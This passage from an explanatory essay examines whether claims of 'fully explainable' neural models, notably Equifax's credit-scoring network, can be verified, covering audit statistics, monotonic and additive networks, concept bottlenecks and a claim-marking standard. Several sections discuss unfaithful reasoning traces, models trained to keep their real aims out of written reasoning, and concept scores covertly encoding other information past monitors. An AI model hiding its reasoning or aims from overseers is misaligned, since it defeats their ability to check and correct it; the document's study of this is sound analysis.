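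These verifiers work from the model's weights, which Anna does not have. She would need a regulator or another trusted party with internal access to run one for her and confirm that the weights checked were those of the model used to refuse her.

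## Can anyone verify that a neural model's decisions are fully explainable?

Several companies claim that they can already explain everything their neural networks decide. Equifax, a credit reference agency, sells lenders a neural network called NeuroDecision for scoring borrowers. In a 2023 conference presentation, *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management*, Equifax claims that "we can explain every decision taken, for every observation" and calls this kind of model "fully explainable". Its *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach* describes the reasons given as "always logical and actionable for the consumer". Equifax is more careful in *comparing scores and reason codes in credit scoring systems*, which presents explanations that are "right for every consumer, every time" only as a goal.

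FICO, another credit-scoring company, makes a weaker claim. In *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, Nalborski, Zoldi and colleagues (2025) concede that fully interpreting a network's hidden layers is "very challenging", then present a training method that supplies "human traceable and readable reasons".

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the boldest claim, which covered AI in general. In a 2023 briefing to the US President, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, it said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the worry that AI models are black boxes, but it did not name the advancements. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of neural networks, replied that almost any machine-learning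 researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, later admitted under pressure that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect" and admitted he had not proofread it.

Some researchers make a related assumption, that a model's reasoning trace faithfully explains its answer. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge how much each one relied on reasoning traces as explanations. By GPT-4o's judgments, 21.7% of the papers had a method or a safety argument that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in autonomous robots, at 14 of 37. The overall share did not decline over the period.

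The overall figure may be too high. A person who classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels disagreed with 10 of the labels that put papers in the top two categories. A random sample of 100 would contain about 22 such labels on average, so nearly half may have been wrong. Most of the disputed papers used traces for a technical purpose, such as a training reward, without claiming that the traces explained anything. The true share could be closer to one in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged in those categories.

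### What "fully" could mean

"Fully explainable" can mean at least six things, each requiring different evidence, so anyone checking the claim first has to find out which one is meant.

| Possible meaning | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision comes with an explanation | A complete log with an explanation in each entry | One entry without an explanation | The decision log |
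| The company can reproduce every decision | A successful replay of every entry | One failed replay on deterministic servers | The log, the weights and the serving software |
| The stated reasons are the real ones in most cases | Reruns of randomly chosen decisions with the stated reasons changed | Many cases in which something else made the difference | The log and black-box access |
| The stated reasons are the real ones in every case | A proof that covers all possible inputs | One case in which something else made the difference | The weights for a proof; black-box access for a refutation |
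| The explanation leaves out nothing that mattered | For a large network, no known test | One omitted influence, such as a planted hint | The explanations and black-box access |
| The person affected can understand it | Applicants correctly predict which changes would alter the decision | They predict no better than people without the explanation | Applicants, and someone who can run the model |

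A company can satisfy the first reading with invented explanations. Equifax's phrase "for every observation" suggests the fourth reading, which is the hardest to prove for an ordinary network. Rerunning the model once with a factor removed may not settle it either. If an applicant's debt and past default would each have led to a refusal, removing the debt doesn't change the decision, even though the debt was a sufficient reason for it.

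People could not understand a complete account of a neural model's decision, because it would be too long to read and its numbers would have no labels. If Anyone Builds It contrasts today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant, but nobody can do this for a large language model. In 2024 Leo Gao, who studies the insides of neural networks at OpenAI, thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Even a complete set of labels might not settle which internal explanation is correct, since more than one can pass the same tests.

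Who does the checking also matters. A bank's customers can meet almost none of the access requirements in the table. When a vendor reports that its explanations passed, outsiders are trusting the vendor's choice of test and cases as well as its arithmetic.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen decisions and finds that the stated reason was the real one every time. If explanations are in fact false at a rate p, the chance of getting such a clean result is

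(1 − p)ⁿ

With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest rate that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean cases leave room for a failure rate of 1%, and 3,000 leave room for 0.1%. A bank that refuses 100,000 people a year could pass the larger test and still send false reasons to 100 of them. No number of clean cases brings the bound down to zero, so sampling can never confirm a claim about every decision.

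Published tests are often much smaller. In the hint test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had a perfect score as the monitor, but on only 22 cases. They report a 95% confidence interval of 84.6% to 100% for its accuracy, so it might still be wrong in about one in seven similar cases.

The bound applies only to the kind of decision the auditor sampled. A bound from 3,000 checks on personal loans doesn't cover mortgages, or the same loans after the bank updates its model. The cases also have to be independent. If an auditor makes 3,000 applications by varying 30 templates, and the explanations for each template either all succeed or all fail, the test has only 30 independent cases and the bound is about 10%.

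The auditor must also be able to recognise a false explanation. If the test detects only a share d of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

In the code-security study by Li and colleagues, a jury of three OpenAI models graded 34 analyses that a person had marked incorrect. It called 4 of them incorrect, 27 partially correct and 3 correct. The jury was judging correctness, not faithfulness, but its results show how low d, the share of failures a checker catches, can be. If an auditor counted only the verdict "incorrect" as a failure and the checker was as lenient as this jury, 3,000 clean cases could not rule out a failure rate as high as 0.85%, instead of 0.1%. Under stricter instructions, the jury erred the other way and called almost no analysis correct. In a hint test, d is zero for any influence that nobody thought to plant.

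A company can at least commit to a measurable standard for its explanations. arc42's *grounded explainable loan decision*, a sample requirement for software designers, calls for monthly audits of at least 500 loan decisions. At least 98% of the explanations must be understandable to reviewers and fully supported by source data. Ten failures in 500 would pass, and by the same reasoning the true failure rate could be as high as 3.4%. The requirement is modest, and anyone with the records could check it. However, an explanation can be supported by the data and still be false. For example, the bank might blame debt for a refusal that the loan officer's note had caused.

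### Monotonic networks

The structure of some networks lets people prove a narrower claim for every possible input. Equifax's network is one of these, and by "fully explainable" the company mainly means that the network is *monotonic*. A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input, while holding the others fixed, always moves the score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged.

Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice* (2020) describes how the company trains a neural network so that raising an input can't lower the score. A path is a chain of connections from an input to the output, and its sign is the sign of the product of its weights. Training penalizes negative paths in order to remove them. If none remain, and no unit's output falls when the weighted sum of its inputs rises, the network has the intended property.

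The small loan network from earlier happens to be monotonic:

income, first unit: 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8

income, second unit: −0.5 × −2.0 = 1.0

debt, first unit: −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2

debt, second unit: 1.0 × −2.0 = −2.0

Both paths from income are positive and both from debt are negative. (Equifax reverses the sign of inputs like debt before training, which would make all four positive.) These four multiplications prove that more income never lowers anyone's score and more debt never raises it. The checker needs the weights but doesn't need to do any sampling, and should check the finished network because a penalty discourages negative paths without forbidding them.

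Knowing the direction of each effect doesn't show which factor mattered most. To rank its reasons, Equifax can compute Shapley values using the highest possible score as the reference. In a monotonic network, none of these values can then be positive, so the explanation never presents a bad credit history as a point in the applicant's favour. But the ranking depends on the reference, which the bank can choose even when the network is monotonic. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, the best possible applicant has an income of 1 and no debt, while our applicant has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.9. Income accounts for −0.92 of the difference in their scores and debt for −1.68, so the letter would put debt first. If the bank instead compares the applicant with an approved customer who has an income of 1 and a debt of 0.8, income accounts for −1.12 and debt for −0.32, so the letter would put income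 first.

The guarantee also applies to the network's inputs, which may differ from the facts a customer would recognise. In the UK data, people who used 10% to 20% of their credit card limit defaulted least, so risk falls and then rises as use increases. Equifax splits this figure into two inputs, one for use up to 10% and one for use above it, and makes the network monotonic in each. A customer can't conclude that using the card less will always help. Equifax also fills in some missing values with a number held by people who default at the same rate as those whose value is missing. A reason based on that input would refer to a figure nobody recorded.

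Equifax's main argument for the constraint is that neural networks without it produce absurd explanations. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that unconstrained models produced "nonsensical explanations for consumers" in all four of the cases it examined. In a test on Spanish loans, Equifax found cases in which an unconstrained model raised a borrower's score for spending more days in default. But if the model did that, an explanation that reported it was faithful, and the fault lay in the model. The constraint removes this behaviour, which helps borrowers and makes the reasons more plausible, but an explanation can still list the wrong reason first.

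The constraint seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The Spanish test, supervised by the Bank of Spain, used three years of consumer loans from Sabadell Bank. On later loans, Equifax measured 2.0% more predictive power for NeuroDecision than for logistic regression, the traditional method, and 1.9% more for an unconstrained neural network. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the constraint reduced the gain from 3.5% to 2.6%.

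Equifax concludes from this and other projects that such constrained models "always" predict better than logistic regression, but one of its own earlier tests is an exception. In that test, Equifax compared NeuroDecision with lenders' existing scorecards on two groups of UK borrowers. The table gives Gini scores on later applications, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 means the model ranked borrowers perfectly by risk.

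| Borrowers | Logistic scorecard | Unconstrained network | NeuroDecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime (low risk) | 55.80 | 55.40 | 56.49 |
| Subprime (high risk) | 32.86 | 31.05 | 30.45 |

Equifax warns that the later subprime results may be unreliable. On subprime borrowers from the original period, NeuroDecision outperformed the scorecard, 34.19 to 31.50. The scorecards used only 19 and 13 facts about each borrower, while the networks used 46 and 48. A lender that cares about readable decisions might reasonably keep the scorecard.

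Equifax quotes the Bank of Spain as concluding that constrained models can give lenders a similarly explainable alternative to logistic models. This claim is sensible, but much weaker than a claim that every decision can be explained.

### Additive networks and concept bottlenecks

A *neural additive model*, which adds up the outputs of a separate small network for each input, gives a stronger guarantee about each factor's share:

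score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …

Each of these functions depends on one number, so the bank can draw it as a curve and anyone can read off what a given debt adds to the score. Cutting debt from 0.9 to 0.5 changes every applicant's score by the same amount. The order in which SHAP switches on the features doesn't affect their shares, so the shares are exact once the bank has chosen a reference. But the curves can have any shape, and a sudden jump in one may have no good justification. If the inputs are correlated, another equally accurate model might have quite different curves.

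In exchange, the model can't represent interactions between inputs. For example, high debt might be a bad sign in an employee but a good sign in the owner of a growing business. The model has to use the same debt curve for both, so it will either score debt wrongly for one group or give it no weight. The loss of accuracy depends on how common such patterns are, and a bank can measure it by comparing the model with an unrestricted network trained on the same data. Developers can add a few functions of two inputs, each of which a person can still read as a chart.

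A *concept bottleneck* suits inputs such as photographs and letters, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. One network scores the input on concepts that people have named, and a simple rule makes the decision from those scores alone. For a loan, a language model might process the whole application file and output a yes or no for each of two concepts, stable income and manageable debt. The rule approves the loan if both outputs are yes.

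The guarantee covers the second step. Anyone can change an answer and see what happens to the decision, and if there are ten yes-or-no concepts, an auditor can list the decision for all 1,024 combinations of answers. The first step is still as opaque as any other neural network. If the loan officer's note makes the model answer that the debt is unmanageable, the explanation will be "unmanageable debt", with no reference to the note.

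The concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. If scores can be values such as 0.62 or 0.63 instead of just yes or no, the model can learn to use the small differences to encode something else that helps the prediction, such as the applicant's postcode. Rounding every score to yes or no limits this, but it also discards detail the decision might need. The model is less accurate whenever something relevant doesn't fit any of the concepts, and people have to label many training examples for each concept they add.

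Monotonicity hardly makes sense for free text, because letters of complaint have no natural order in the way that debts can be ordered by size. Only the concept bottleneck helps with documents, and it doesn't explain how the model derives the concepts from the text.

### Marking each link in a claim

Vendors could make their claims easier to check by stating which parts they have tested. Li and colleagues propose a standard format for this, which they designed for claims about reasoning traces. The author of a claim first states the property claimed, the model and cases it covers, the material examined, the method and the baseline for comparison. The author then breaks the claim into links, from the model to its reasoning trace, for example, and from the trace to a monitor's verdict. Each link gets one of three marks:

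- **Supported:** a test gave evidence for it.
- **Unsupported:** a test failed to give evidence for it, perhaps because the result was inconclusive.
- **Assumed:** nobody has tested it, and the author says how someone could.

A conclusion is *licensed* if every link it needs is supported, *conditionally licensed* if some links are assumed and none is unsupported, and *not licensed* if any link is unsupported.

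Li and colleagues illustrate this by applying the results of their own hint test to a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to misleading claims from authorities. The university may use the monitor to flag answers that such a claim has changed, because that link is supported, but it may not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because the link from the model to the trace is unsupported.

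The format also works for Equifax's claim that it can explain every decision, with the listed reasons in place of the trace:

| Link | Mark | Evidence, or the test that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the network to the direction of each factor's effect | Supported | A network without negative paths is monotonic, and Equifax reports no exceptions among individual borrowers |
| From the network to the reasons listed first | Assumed | Change the top reason in a random sample of refusals, and compare the effect with that of changing other factors |
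| From the listed reasons to the applicant's understanding | Assumed | Ask applicants to predict which changes would get them approved |
| From the tested network to the one in use | Assumed | Compare the weights in use with a published commitment |

We can conclude that a worse value of any input never improves a borrower's score, but even this relies on Equifax's own account until someone outside the company checks the weights. The claim "these are the reasons you were refused" is justified only under certain conditions. The same is true of "we can explain every decision", if it means that the listed reasons are the real ones and that applicants can understand them.

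That last result is rather generous and shows a weakness in the standard. A vendor that tests a link and gets an inconclusive result must mark it unsupported and loses its licence, while a vendor that never runs the test can mark the same link as assumed and keep a conditional licence. A buyer should treat "conditionally licensed" as "not yet shown" and ask when the vendor will run the tests it names.

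The standard also doesn't define how much evidence counts as support. Li and colleagues mark the monitor's link as supported based on 22 cases, and a rule that used only the final answers did just as well on those cases. They disclose both facts, so readers can disagree with the mark. The a16z statement could not be marked at all, because it specifies no model, property or test.

### Is a partial explanation enough?

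A practical objection is that people rarely need a full explanation. A partial one can be very useful to engineers, doctors and safety monitors if they can test it.

If Anyone Builds It describes a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce, in which Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked at which of the model's activations were strongest as it processed the question, especially at the word "bigger". Some were linked to the 9/11 attacks, to dates and to Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. They had explained very little of what the model computed, but it was enough to find a fault, and the correction showed that they had found a real cause.

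Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, applauded the demonstration but was less hopeful about what it showed. He argued that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from knowing everything that one of them means. Both views are reasonable because they concern different uses. Transluce needed to fix one known error, but someone who wants to rule out unnoticed errors needs an explanation that leaves out nothing important.

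Barez and colleagues consider a medical version of the objection. A model might diagnose a patient by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justify the diagnosis from textbook knowledge. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can still use it to check the diagnosis. They worry that doctors will trust the model too much, and that the textbook account will hide systematic errors in the copying. This is less serious when the doctor can examine the patient and order a test, because the doctor then doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its suggestion. But a series of good textbook justifications could mislead a hospital that wants to know when the model will fail, since predicting that requires knowing how the model reaches its diagnoses.

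Li and colleagues accept that partial monitoring is useful, and object only when people present evidence for one property as evidence for another. They expect stronger monitors to do better than the ones they tested, but point out that once a monitor may be better than human experts, agreement with the experts no longer shows that it is right. Researchers then need other evidence. For example, they can test a claimed security flaw by running the attack.

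Another objection is that people don't meet this standard either. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their own choices, and banks have never had to provide a complete account of a loan officer's thinking. Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold models to a higher standard. People in important jobs can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Training can teach a model to keep its real aims out of its written reasoning, and people don't normally undergo such training. Researchers may also inspect a model's activations in a way that nobody may inspect a person's thoughts.

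The first of these is the most convincing, but it supports checking explanations against other evidence, which doesn't require them to be complete. The third is weaker than it sounds because, although researchers can look inside a model, Barez and colleagues themselves note that the tools for doing so are expensive, do not scale to the most advanced models and produce results that even experts can find hard to interpret.
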